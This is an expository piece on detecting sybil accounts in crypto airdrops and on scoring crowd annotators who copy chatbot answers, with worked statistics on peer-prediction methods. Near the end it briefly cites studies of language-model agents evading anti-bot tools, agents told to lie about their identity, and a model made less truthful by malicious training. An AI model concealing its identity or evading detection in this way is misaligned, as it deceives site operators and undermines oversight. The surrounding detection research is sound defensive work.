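If each account earns $100 and costs $15 to run, a farmer who spends $2,000 on software loses $300 with 20 accounts and makes $83,000 with 1,000. *Airdrop Sybil Attack detection framework supported by machine learning* (Kaczyński and Wiącek, 2026) cites one farmer who collected 933,365 tokens, worth more than $1 million, from the blockchain network Arbitrum.

Projects try to raise c through their eligibility rules. Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, required two transfers and a total volume of $1,000. Its founder said there were "way too many Sybil attackers" between $500 and $1,000, according to The Block's *Ethereum bridge Hop Protocol unveils token and airdrop for early users*. But a farmer can pass the same $1,000 through one account after another, so each account costs only the transfer fees. Douceur found the same weakness in tests that people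 take one at a time.

How a reward is calculated also affects whether a person gains by using many accounts. According to Optimism's *Airdrop 1*, the network gave 776.86 OP tokens to every address that met its basic rule, so a person with ten such addresses received ten times as much. Hop paid its lenders according to the size and length of their loans. Splitting a loan between ten accounts gained them nothing, and Hop did not look for sybils in that part of the airdrop. A leaderboard can't use this solution because it is meant to give each person's opinion the same weight, however much they spend.

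In a study of nine major airdrops, recipients quickly sold up to 66% of the tokens, often in their first transaction after claiming them. The study attributes this largely to farmers. But quick selling is weak evidence against any particular account, since an honest recipient may prefer cash.

### Following the money

Every transaction on these blockchains carries a fee, so a new account needs funds before it can do anything. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes two basic funding patterns. In a star, one central account sends money to all the others. In a chain, the first account does what the airdrop requires and sends the remaining money to the second, which does the same, and so on.

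Arbitrum's *sybil detection*, the public description of its method, explains how a project can search for such patterns:

1. Remove addresses that belong to exchanges, bridges between blockchains and other services, since these deal with thousands of unrelated people.
2. Draw one network of all transfers between the remaining addresses, and a second that includes only the first payment into each account and the last payment out.
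3. Separate each network into groups of connected addresses.
4. Divide large groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of accounts that have unusually many links to one another.
5. Examine the groups for known signs, such as more than 20 addresses passing funds around, a shared source of money or similar activity.

Liu and Zhu warn that customers who withdraw money from the same exchange form a perfect star around its wallet, and may look alike if the service offers only a few functions. Removing the exchange prevents these false alarms, but can also remove a real link between a farmer's accounts.

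### Comparing what accounts do

Shared funding is stronger evidence that one person runs the accounts when the accounts also behave alike. Liu and Zhu list each account's actions in order and break the list into ordered pairs. An account that sends tokens, adds funds to a pool, converts tokens and then stakes them (locks them up for a reward) produces six pairs, such as "send before convert". An account that sends, converts and stakes produces three, all of which are among the six. The similarity is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both accounts, here 3/6, or 0.5. Adding an occasional random action therefore doesn't completely hide the resemblance between a farmer's accounts. If the second account performed its three actions in reverse, the two would share no pairs and the similarity would be zero.

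A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups accounts that have enough close neighbors and leaves the rest ungrouped. Finally, Liu and Zhu search each group for stars and chains. In one star from the Hop data, three accounts had each moved 0.9936, 1.0007, 0.9985 and 0.9985 tokens, in the same order and between the same blockchains. Separate people would be very unlikely to do this by chance. But Liu and Zhu had no confirmed list of sybils, so they could not measure how often the method was wrong. Honest accounts can also have similar histories, because many users follow the same online tutorial.

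### Learning from labeled examples

Graph neural networks learn such patterns from examples. The program starts with details about each account, such as its age and trading volume, and repeatedly combines them with details about the accounts it dealt with. After a few rounds, the combined description also reflects the surrounding accounts, and the program uses it to estimate whether the account is a sybil.

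In *ARTEMIS* (2024), Zhou, Chen and colleagues applied this approach to Blur, a market for digital collectibles. Among 123,815 airdrops, they labeled 4,808 recipients as "airdrop hunters". Their program found 83.3% of the hunters, and 82.0% of the accounts it flagged were hunters. The best method that ignored links between accounts found 59.7% of the hunters, and 79.3% of the accounts it flagged were hunters. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) reports that a different program, which also looked at when accounts were active, found 91.8% of sybils.

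These figures measure agreement with uncertain labels. Zhou and colleagues created their labels by clustering accounts, comparing the clusters with airdrop records and inspecting samples. A program trained on such labels can reproduce their mistakes and still score well. Zhou and colleagues recommend using their program to help human analysts, because fully automatic use might be too aggressive.

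Kaczyński and Wiącek's study of the ZKsync network shows how much a classifier can depend on a few labels. They first trained a graph neural network on artificial examples of stars, chains and normal networks. It classified more than 98% of new artificial examples correctly, but only 7.4% of real ones. They then had one person label 1,052 real networks, mainly by shape, and added some artificial ones. Accuracy on this mixture reached 98%, which shows that the program had learned to recognize the shapes that person considered suspicious.

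Their full system combined this program with checks on activity, creation times and fees, and flagged 76% of 49,249 accounts. To tune it, they labeled 85 addresses as sybils and 13 as normal by hand. The best version had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed sybils and false alarms) of 0.949. Flagging all 98 addresses as sybils would have scored 0.929. If the reported score covers all 98, the best version must have caught 84 sybils, missed one, and wrongly flagged eight of the 13 normal addresses.

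Kaczyński and Wiącek find the high total plausible because half the accounts had never made a transaction and probably existed only to make a central account look busy. That reasonably explains those accounts, but it doesn't show how the system treats active, honest users.

Researchers also disagree about whom they are looking for. Li, Chen and Cai (2026), in *From Slang to Standards*, argue that nobody had defined "airdrop hunter" consistently, so results from different datasets are hard to compare. They surveyed specialists to develop a shared definition and 15 indicators. Four of these, including long-term activity and varied holdings, count in an account's favor, which could protect an honest person who shares a funding source with an airdrop hunter.

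### Using friendships as evidence

Other methods use social ties. SybilGuard, a protocol for peer-to-peer networks, treats a link between two accounts as a sign that their owners trust each other. One person can open a thousand accounts and link them to each other, but still has to persuade real people to link to them. The network should therefore contain a large honest region and a fake region, with few links between the two.

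SybilGuard traces one path of links from a trusted account and another from the account it is checking, and accepts that account if the paths cross. Paths that start among the fakes usually stay there, because few links connect fakes to honest accounts. The number of fakes that get in depends mainly on how many honest people the attacker has fooled into linking to a fake, and much less on how many accounts the attacker opens.

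The method works only if fake accounts have few links to honest ones. That may be true when the links are close friendships, but it is doubtful on a forum where anyone can follow or reply to a stranger. An honest newcomer with no friends on the site can also look like a fake. The method would miss paid participants who post from their own long-standing accounts, since their friendships are real.

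### How airdrop organizers decided who was a sybil

Organizers of large airdrops had to exclude accounts without knowing for certain who owned them.

| Airdrop | Addresses considered or eligible | Addresses excluded or listed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, 2022 | 248,699 eligible | 17,000 in a second round | Public reports and unpublished filters |
| Hop, 2022 | 43,058 initially eligible | 10,253 before public reports | Links between accounts |
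| Arbitrum, 2023 | 625,143 eligible | No total given | Transfers, similar activity and manual checks |
| LayerZero, 2024 | Almost 6 million users' addresses | 803,093 on a published list | Self-reports and analysts' lists |
| Linea | 1,297,203 checked | 516,960 | Similar behavior, with samples checked by hand |

Optimism removed the 17,000 addresses after members of the public reported sybils that its first filters had missed. This recovered 14 million OP, or about 820 per address. Optimism published the list of addresses but kept the new filters secret to protect future airdrops. Secrecy makes the filters harder to evade, but it prevents outsiders from checking them and makes it harder for people on the list to challenge their removal.

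Hop Protocol's *Introducing Hop DAO* offered informants 25% of the tokens their reports saved. Each report had to eliminate at least 20 related addresses, and Hop refused reports with more than a negligible chance of excluding legitimate users. A year later, shanefontaine (2023), in *[HIP-30] HOP Airdrop Sybil Hunter Distribution*, put the savings at almost 3.5 million tokens and proposed paying 869,567 of them to 35 recipients. According to DL News, one informant said that someone had admitted controlling 35 listed addresses and offered a bribe to delete a report. If true, this is a rare case of an owner confirming an informant's suspicion.

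Arbitrum worked with the analytics company Nansen, whose *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* describes a points system in which an address needed at least three points for past activity to qualify. Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* says the organizers merged each suspicious cluster into a single recipient, but The Block reported that the clusters were ineligible.

The security researcher X-explore later estimated that 148,595 sybil addresses, almost a quarter of the eligible list, had still received tokens. It put their share of the airdrop at 21.8%, according to crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks*. X-explore's estimate comes from a second detector, so the gap between the two results could reflect sybils the first detector missed, false alarms by X-explore, or both. Nansen acknowledges, in a Chinese version of its report that Coinlive published,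 that genuine and sybil addresses can show exactly the same pattern on the blockchain.

LayerZero, which connects different blockchains, offered farmers 15% of their intended tokens if they reported themselves within 14 days (Mitch, 2024, *Addressing Sybil Activity*). Those it caught later would receive nothing, and informants would receive 10%. A farmer who ignored the offer would keep everything unless caught, so confessing paid more on average only if the chance of getting caught was above 85%. Hop had offered 25%, which put the threshold at 75%.

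LayerZero's chief executive said that owners had reported up to 100,000 addresses by 13 May, according to ForkLog. Owners had to sign a message from each address to prove that they controlled it. When one person signs for many addresses, those signatures are about the best label available. But the sample is biased, because farmers who thought they had hidden their accounts well had little reason to come forward. A detector tested only on confessions would probably seem more accurate than it is. A nervous honest user might also confess to keep 15%, and a signature from one address doesn't show that its owner has others.

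LayerZero counted sending $0.01 back and forth between blockchains, or using certain apps popular with farmers, as sybil activity, although one person with one account could do either. Some of its labels may therefore identify people it did not want to reward, whether or not they had several accounts.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of sybils and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are actually sybils depends on how common sybils are. The table shows the results for a site with one million accounts.

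| | 20% of accounts are sybils | 1% of accounts are sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Sybils flagged | 180,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest accounts | 800,000 | 990,000 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 40,000 | 49,500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 85% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When sybils are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the many honest accounts produces more wrong flags than correct ones. To keep the share of flags that are wrong at 18% on the second site, the detector could flag only about 0.2% of honest accounts. A test on equal numbers of sybils and honest accounts would hide this problem, because only about 5% of the flags would be wrong.

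A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If an independent check with the same error rates reviewed the accounts flagged on the second site, 8,100 sybils and 2,475 honest accounts would still be flagged, so 23% of the remaining flags would be wrong. But checks on funding and activity are not fully independent. Two people who follow the same tutorial may use the same exchange and then take the same steps, so both checks could flag them.

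Organizers often respond by requiring stronger evidence. Polk reports in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* that Nansen first flagged 654,443 addresses for the Linea network, slightly more than half of those it checked. It then cleared 137,483 of them by raising its thresholds to spare people with a few wallets and focus on larger operations, typically with about 20 connected wallets. All the addresses had already passed a check meant to show that a human owned them.

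LayerZero similarly cut its list of flagged addresses from more than two million to 803,093, according to crypto.news' *LayerZero spots 800k Sybil addresses airdrop scheme*. Neither change shows how many of the cleared addresses were honest. The organizers were deciding how many sybils to tolerate in order to spare honest users, and they couldn't settle that with a statistical method.

Appeals can reveal mistakes, and Linea's organizers opened a website for disputes, but farmers can appeal too. LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within a few hours, according to ForkLog, far more than a small team could examine carefully. Paying informants also gives people a reason to accuse others on weak evidence, which is why it mattered that Hop insisted on easily verified reports. Kaczyński and Wiącek add that farmers can deliberately make honest accounts look connected to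 their own.

Developers of AI systems can reduce the harm from mistakes. An airdrop organizer usually has to pay an account or refuse it, but a developer can keep every label and give a suspicious group less weight. Arbitrum did something similar when it merged clusters. Counting 20 linked annotators as one limits a possible sybil operator's influence without banning anyone. If the 20 are in fact separate people, they all still get paid, but the developer loses up to 19 independent opinions.

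### Who could see the traces elsewhere

On a public blockchain, anyone can trace an account's payments. Forums and labeling platforms hold different evidence, and most of it is private.

| Party | Payments | Devices and connections | Timing | Posts or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling platform | Payout accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forum or leaderboard | Usually none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
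| Chatbot company | Subscriptions | Yes | Yes | Chats and ratings |
| Developer buying labels | Only if the platform shares them | Only if the platform shares them | Sometimes | Yes |
| Developer using a web crawl | No | No | Only dates shown on the page | Text that survives extraction |

Labeling platforms are in the best position to adapt the airdrop methods. They could check whether accounts pay into the same bank account, as a farmer's accounts may do, rather than whether they were funded from the same wallet. Shared devices and matching work hours could replace similar transaction histories as evidence. Each sign also has innocent explanations. Relatives may share a computer, and everyone in a labeling office may use one internet connection. Rented accounts can hide a shared operator, because one worker can use several accounts with different legal owners and payout details.

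On these platforms too, the share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common sybils are. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* puts the low end of its estimate for Mechanical Turk at a third of accounts. At that rate, about 10% of the example detector's flags would be wrong. On a forum where 1% of accounts are sybils, most of the same detector's flags would be on honest people's accounts.

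A developer who trains on crawled forum pages has very little evidence for linking accounts. Its copy of a thread may contain usernames and dates, but not connection or payment records, and text extraction may remove even the usernames. Labeling platforms could attach an anonymous group number to accounts that seem linked. Developers who buy from them could then adjust how much weight they give those accounts' labels without seeing anyone's bank details.

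Payments can also reveal coordination among accounts that belong to different people. If a manufacturer pays 50 cyclists to praise its lock, the payments form a star, with one payer linked to 50 recipients. An airdrop organizer looking for people with more than one account should clear all 50 cyclists, but an AI developer should still treat their posts as coordinated.

### When software varies each account

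Many of these methods rely on farmers repeating themselves to save effort. A language model can now write differently for every account, and a software agent can vary what each account does and when. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), generated text has made grammatical errors and simple repetition obsolete as ways to detect bots. Newer detectors combine the meaning of posts with links between accounts, or look for a sudden change in an account's style. Such a change may mean that the owner has sold the account, or that an honest user has started using a chatbot.

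Tests in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) suggest that detectors can still find sybils after their activity is disguised. A standard detector found every sybil before the researchers disguised the accounts' activity, and 97.3% after a light disguise. A method that measures how well two activity records compress together still found all of them. The disguises were artificial and not modeled on real campaigns. The rates also cover only sybils, so they don't show how many honest accounts either method would flag.

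*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) tested six agents that use language models to browse the web. Some got past every anti-bot tool in the test, but combined traces from the network connection, web requests and browser distinguished all six from people and from one another. Attempts at stealth often made agents easier to detect. This helps site operators, who can record such traces, but not developers who have only the text.

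*Say Shibboleth* (2026) examined whether an agent's behavior reveals which language model it uses. The test identified the model in 81% of ordinary runs and in 77% of runs where the researchers told the agent to lie about its identity. Knowing the model doesn't identify the operator, however, because thousands of unrelated people may use the same one. Like a detector that treats an exchange's customers as a single farmer, one that treated everyone using the same model as one person would wrongly group unrelated people.

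None of these studies tested a forum or labeling platform on which one operator ran many deliberately varied accounts, so it is unknown how often a site would catch such an operator. Similar wording and timing will probably become weaker evidence, because software can easily vary them. Getting a separate phone number, payout account and internet connection for each account still takes money or effort. For software agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends both limiting each person to one basic credential and searching account records and behavior for sybils that get through.

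Kaczyński and Wiącek expect farmers to make their payment networks messy enough to look normal, which would defeat detectors that rely on the network's shape but also make farming more expensive. Kaczyński and Wiącek also note that an organized group can hire people to run the accounts by hand. If each person uses only their own account, there are no sybils to find, and any sign of coordination would have to come from the payer, the instructions or the answers.

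## Scoring annotators by what their answers share

When 20 people copy the same chatbot from 20 separate accounts, their answers may be the only evidence. A choice between answer A and answer B has no writing style to examine, so a developer has to look for patterns across many choices. The standard methods for finding these patterns were developed before ChatGPT, when the main concern was annotators who guessed.

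### Test questions, majorities and error rates

The simplest method is to mix in test questions whose answers the developer already knows. These expose annotators who click at random, but an annotator who copies from a good model will do well on them. If a developer requires 17 correct answers out of 20, an honest annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing, while someone who copies a model that is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance.

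Language models can classify texts better than crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students substantially more than the crowd workers did. If a developer had used the students' labels as test answers, a typical crowd worker would probably have scored higher by copying a recent model's answers.

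Preference data is even harder to test, because most comparisons have no known correct choice. A developer can only test with pairs in which one answer is obviously worse, and a model will usually pick out the worse answer too.

Another method scores annotators by how often they agree with others on the same questions. Suppose any two honest annotators agree 80% of the time, two people who copy the same model always agree, and an honest annotator agrees with a copier 50% of the time. If a share c of the other annotators are copiers, the average agreement is:

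honest annotator: 0.8(1 − c) + 0.5c

copier: 0.5(1 − c) + c

The two are equal when c is 37.5%, and above that share the copiers look more reliable. The threshold falls as the model's answers get closer to human opinion. If copiers agree with honest annotators 70% of the time, the threshold is 25%. If they agree 80% of the time, two copiers are enough to outscore everyone else.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often she labels a harmless comment toxic. The developer knows neither the error rates nor the right answers at the start, so an algorithm estimates each from the other:

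1. Start with a guess at the right answers, for example the majority's.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing her answers with the guesses.
3. Revise the guesses, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

This works well if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that six honest annotators and four copiers label comments, half of which are toxic. The honest ones are right about 89% of the time, so any two of them agree about 80% of the time. The copiers all give the same answers, which are unrelated to the truth. The correct explanation is that six people are fairly accurate and four are no better than chance. But the data fit better with the four copiers always being right and the other six guessing, because that accounts for the copiers' perfect agreement. Each comment favors the wrong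 explanation by a factor of about two on average, so 20 comments favor it by a factor of about a million. The algorithm may still settle on the correct explanation if it starts close enough to it.

Researchers still rely on checks like these. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of commonsense judgements about duration, used only crowd workers with approval rates above 95% and collected five labels per task. The study estimated each worker's competence from the labels and filtered out unreliable answers until agreement reached a set level. Five workers who copied one model would reach that level immediately. The approval rule may not exclude them either, since researchers on Prolific pay for almost all AI-assisted submissions.

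### Agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction methods score a person's answers by their statistical relation to other people's answers, without needing to know the correct ones. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the original version because paying for simple agreement can penalize honesty. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and 85% of buyers like a good product while 45% like a poor one. A buyer who dislikes the product should conclude that it is probably poor, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If the site pays her for matching the next buyer's rating, she can expect to earn more by falsely reporting that she liked it.

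Under peer prediction, the site turns her rating into a forecast. A bad rating implies a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, and a good rating implies 71%. The site pays her according to the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to the next buyer's rating. If the next buyer is honest, an honest rating after a bad experience earns −0.69 on average and a false one earns −0.75, so honesty pays better. The site can add a constant to make the payments positive.

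However, the site has to know all these probabilities in advance, and buyers can earn more if they all stop reporting honestly. If everyone always reports satisfaction, each earns −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved both problems for yes-or-no questions by looking at several questions per person. Their score rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same question, then subtracts the agreement that their answers to other questions would lead one to expect:

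score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

If everyone always answers "toxic", both terms are 1 and the score is zero. Random clicking also earns zero on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when everyone works carefully and reports honestly, nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, and that no other stable arrangement pays more. Their proof assumes that an annotator who makes no effort is right only half the time. That was reasonable in 2013, but an annotator can now get good answers from a chatbot with almost no effort.

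Correlated agreement extends this method to questions with more than two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, treat two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict. For answers i and j, they calculate:

Δ(i, j) = P(one annotator answers i and the other answers j) − P(i) × P(j)

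In the paper's example, both annotators give the first answer on 40% of questions, and each gives it 55% of the time overall. Δ is 0.40 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.10. Because Δ is positive, this pair of answers counts as agreement. In a task about emotions, "joyful" and "happy" might also count as agreement. Under this method, no strategy earns more than honesty, and answering without looking at the question earns less, but only if the annotators share no other source of answers.

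Annotators who copy answers from the same language model can score higher than honest annotators. Suppose half of a set of comments are toxic and honest annotators agree on 80% of them. They would also agree on 50% of randomly matched pairs of different comments, so they score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two people who copy the same model agree on every comment. If the model labels half the comments toxic, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

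Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that this problem is general. They considered students who grade one another's essays and can all see the length and formatting at a glance. A scoring rule that uses only the students' grades, with no prior knowledge of what honest grades look like, cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about formatting. Gao and colleagues proved that for any such rule, there are situations in which everyone earns more by grading on length and formatting than by reading the essays.

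### Comparing questions on which the model gave the same answer

If annotators copy their answers from a language model, the developer can get that model's answers too. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the suspected model on the questions, then applying correlated agreement separately to each group of questions on which the model gave the same answer.

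In the toxicity example, the developer would first take only the comments that the model labeled toxic. Copiers label all of these toxic, so they agree just as often across different comments as on the same comment, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0. If honest annotators' answers are independent of the model's, about half of these comments still look toxic to them, and their score stays at 0.3. Both scores are the same for the comments that the model labeled harmless.

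| Pair of annotators | Score over all comments | Score within comments that the model labeled alike |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Two copiers | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One of each | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

The general version, called conditioned correlated agreement, adds the model's answer k to the earlier formula:

Δ(i, j, k) = P(i and j | model answers k) − P(i | model answers k) × P(j | model answers k)

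The function T(i, j, k) is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. To score Anna against Ben on question q, the developer picks another question q′ that Ben answered and to which the model also gave answer k. The score is then:

T(Anna's answer to q, Ben's answer to q, k) − T(Anna's answer to q, Ben's answer to q′, k)

Anna's final score is an average over her questions and randomly chosen peers. The developer can estimate Δ from the annotators' answers, so the method needs no training examples of cheating.

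Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The broader one covers annotators who combine their own view with a model's in any way. It holds if the developer's copy of the model's answers already contains nearly everything that a copier's answers reveal about the truth, and nearly everything that copiers' answers have in common beyond the truth. The narrower one covers annotators who, on any given question, either answer honestly or ignore their own view and copy or guess. It requires only that, among questions to which the model gave the same answer, two honest annotators' answers share more information than two copiers' answers do, and more than a copier's and an honest annotator's do.

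### Tests with simulated copiers

The researchers tested these conditions on human labels from two sources. Workers on Mechanical Turk had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and annotators from Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers then ran five language models three times each on the same questions.

The conditions for the broad guarantee failed because separate runs of the same model still shared information after the researchers accounted for a third run. The condition for the narrower guarantee held in almost every comparison in which the developer had the right model. It failed only for GPT-4 on the preference data, where two runs shared slightly more information than two people did (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure).

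The researchers replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters to see whether the scores could still identify copiers. Up to 20% of the crowd copied a model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label.

They reported the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means every honest annotator scores above every cheater, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the average AUC on the preference data for each model the copiers used.

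| Model copied | Simple agreement | Agreement on answers that differ from the model's | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

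The new method was far better than the others at detecting annotators who copied GPT-4. In the worst tenth of those trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the other methods' AUCs were 0.45 or lower, so they tended to rank cheaters above honest people. Dawid–Skene did as well as the new method or better at detecting copiers of the other four models. Those copiers stood out as unusual, but GPT-4's did not, because its answers were closer to human opinion. Current models probably resemble GPT-4 more than the other four in this respect, so the first row is the most relevant.

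On the toxicity labels, the new method beat Dawid–Skene with all five models, by 0.06 to 0.14. In most cases, it still beat ordinary correlated agreement when the model was run on only half the questions.

An AUC of 0.85 is still too low for dismissing people automatically. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators cheat, and the scores of cheaters and honest annotators follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flags 10% of honest annotators would flag 90 honest people and only 57 cheaters. As with suspected sybils, giving suspicious work less weight is safer than dismissing the annotator.

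The results may understate the method's accuracy, because the researchers treated all the original annotators as honest. The preference data dates from 2024, so some of those annotators may have used a chatbot.

### Choosing the right model and mixing views

In the main tests, the developer knew which model the copiers used. Real copiers can choose among dozens of models and word their prompts however they like. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately against several candidate models and using the lowest result, since an honest annotator should do well against all of them. This worked when each copier picked one of two models at random and both were among the candidates. The researchers did not test copiers whose model was not among the candidates. They argue that copying matters less if every copier uses a different model, because the answers are then less alike and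 older methods can catch them as outliers.

Annotators can also combine their own judgement with the model's, for example by answering "toxic" if either judgement is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which annotators who mix the two sources in the right way score 8d² more than honest ones, where d is the correlation in the copiers' answers that the developer's model doesn't explain. With d at 0.1, annotators who mix the sources this way score 0.64 and honest ones score 0.56.

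They consider such strategies unrealistic, because the annotator has to do the honest work first and then spoil it. This is true of deliberate cheating, but annotators may also mix views without trying to raise their scores. Someone might read both answers, lean towards A, see that the chatbot prefers B and change her mind. Others may copy the chatbot only when a question seems difficult. The narrower guarantee covers neither case, because it assumes that whether an annotator copies doesn't depend on the question or on her own view.

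For written answers, the researchers tried a rougher version of the method on reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 converted each review into 19 ratings, such as whether the reviewer praised or criticized the paper's novelty. The researchers removed whatever resembled a model-written review before comparing reviewers. This version identified simulated copiers better than a direct comparison did, but the method's mathematical guarantees don't apply to it.

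### Checking a sample against trusted answers

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler approach. The developer asks a trusted person to answer a random sample of the questions, pays annotators for matching those answers, and pays a flat rate for everything else. An annotator's best choice then doesn't depend on what other annotators do. Honest work pays if the developer checks at least this share of answers:

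minimum share = cost of effort / (expected bonus for honest work − expected bonus for copying)

Suppose honest work costs an annotator 10 cents of effort per question, and matching a trusted answer earns a $2 bonus. Honest annotators match 80% of the time, so they earn an average bonus of $1.60 per question the developer checks.

| How often the copied model matches the trusted answer | Average bonus for copying | Share of answers the developer must check |
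|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | 17% |
| 70% | $1.40 | 50% |
| 75% | $1.50 | 100% |
| 80% | $1.60 | No share is enough |

A larger bonus reduces the number of checks in the first three rows, but not in the last. Gao and colleagues point out that if the low-effort signal were perfect, no amount of checking would make people do the work themselves, and nobody would want them to. That is reasonable for grading essays, but preference data is meant to record people's own opinions, including those a model fails to predict.

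Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues proved that, if honest work is to be the best-paid outcome for everyone, combining checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined takes at least as many checks as paying a flat rate for unchecked work. But they ignored the cost of the rewards, since their main example was course grades. A labeling company pays in cash, so a method with smaller bonuses and more checks might be cheaper overall. The quality of trusted answers also depends on the people who supply them, who must not copy from a model either.

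### One operator with many accounts

Peer prediction gives little protection if one person controls several of the accounts being compared. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that annotators don't know whom the system will compare them with. An operator with 20 accounts doesn't need to know, because she can submit the same answer from all of them.

Suppose an annotator with 20 accounts labels each comment once, honestly, and submits that label from every account, collecting 20 payments for one judgement. Her accounts always agree on the same comment and agree about half the time across different comments, so each pair scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under correlated agreement, compared with 0.3 for two separate honest annotators. Running a language model on the comments doesn't help the developer, because her answers didn't come from a model. Among the comments that the model labeled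 toxic, her accounts agree at about the same rates, so they still score 0.5.

The developer can reduce this advantage by never comparing accounts that seem linked. If it finds every link, her accounts score the same as any other honest annotator's, but their answers are still one person's opinion.

An outside payer causes a similar problem. Miller and colleagues point out that a vendor might bribe reviewers, and show that a site can make its own rewards large enough to outweigh a bribe of a given size. This works if the other reviewer in the comparison is honest. If the vendor has bribed both reviewers, larger rewards for agreement pay them more for giving the vendor's answers.

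More generally, *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) finds that bidders' ability to pose as several people limits what any set of rules can achieve. The paper doesn't discuss annotators, but the operator with 20 accounts exploits the same weakness.

Recent papers extend peer prediction to other problems. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts correlated agreement to systems in which many participants jointly train a model. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to judge language models instead of people. They reward a model's answer according to how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer. Training on this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion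 parameters.

Qiu and colleagues' guarantee holds if all participants start with the same beliefs about what others will answer. If their beliefs differ, it requires a large pool of participants whose beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Twenty accounts with one owner, or 20 annotators who all consult the same chatbot, would violate that condition.

### When the model's answers approach people's

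The 0.3 that honest annotators kept in the toxicity example depended on their answers being independent of the model's. A useful model gives the right answer more often than chance, as honest people do, so part of what they share disappears when the developer compares only questions that the model answered alike. If the model is right a share a of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to people's, the score for two honest annotators becomes:

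score = 0.3 × 4a(1 − a)

This is 0.3 when the model is right 50% of the time, 0.19 at 80%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.06 at 95%. The preference annotators answered about 180 questions each, and with one comparison per question, chance would typically shift a score by about 0.05. An honest annotator would therefore be easy to distinguish from someone who scores zero if the model were right 50% of the time, but hard to distinguish if it were right 95% of the time. More questions would help, but distinguishing 0.06 from zero takes about 25 times as many questions as distinguishing 0.3 from zero with the same certainty.

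Results from political science suggest that some labeling tasks are already close to this point. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the three students scored 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest scored 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students scored 0.28 with one another, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so an experienced team might have agreed more.

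Models also tended to disagree with people on the texts where people disagreed with one another. On the tasks with higher agreement, models matched a student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't. An honest annotator would therefore add to the model's answers mostly on ambiguous texts, where honest people also agree less with one another. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, whatever annotators still share beyond the model's answers may be a common mistake, which the scoring method would reward.

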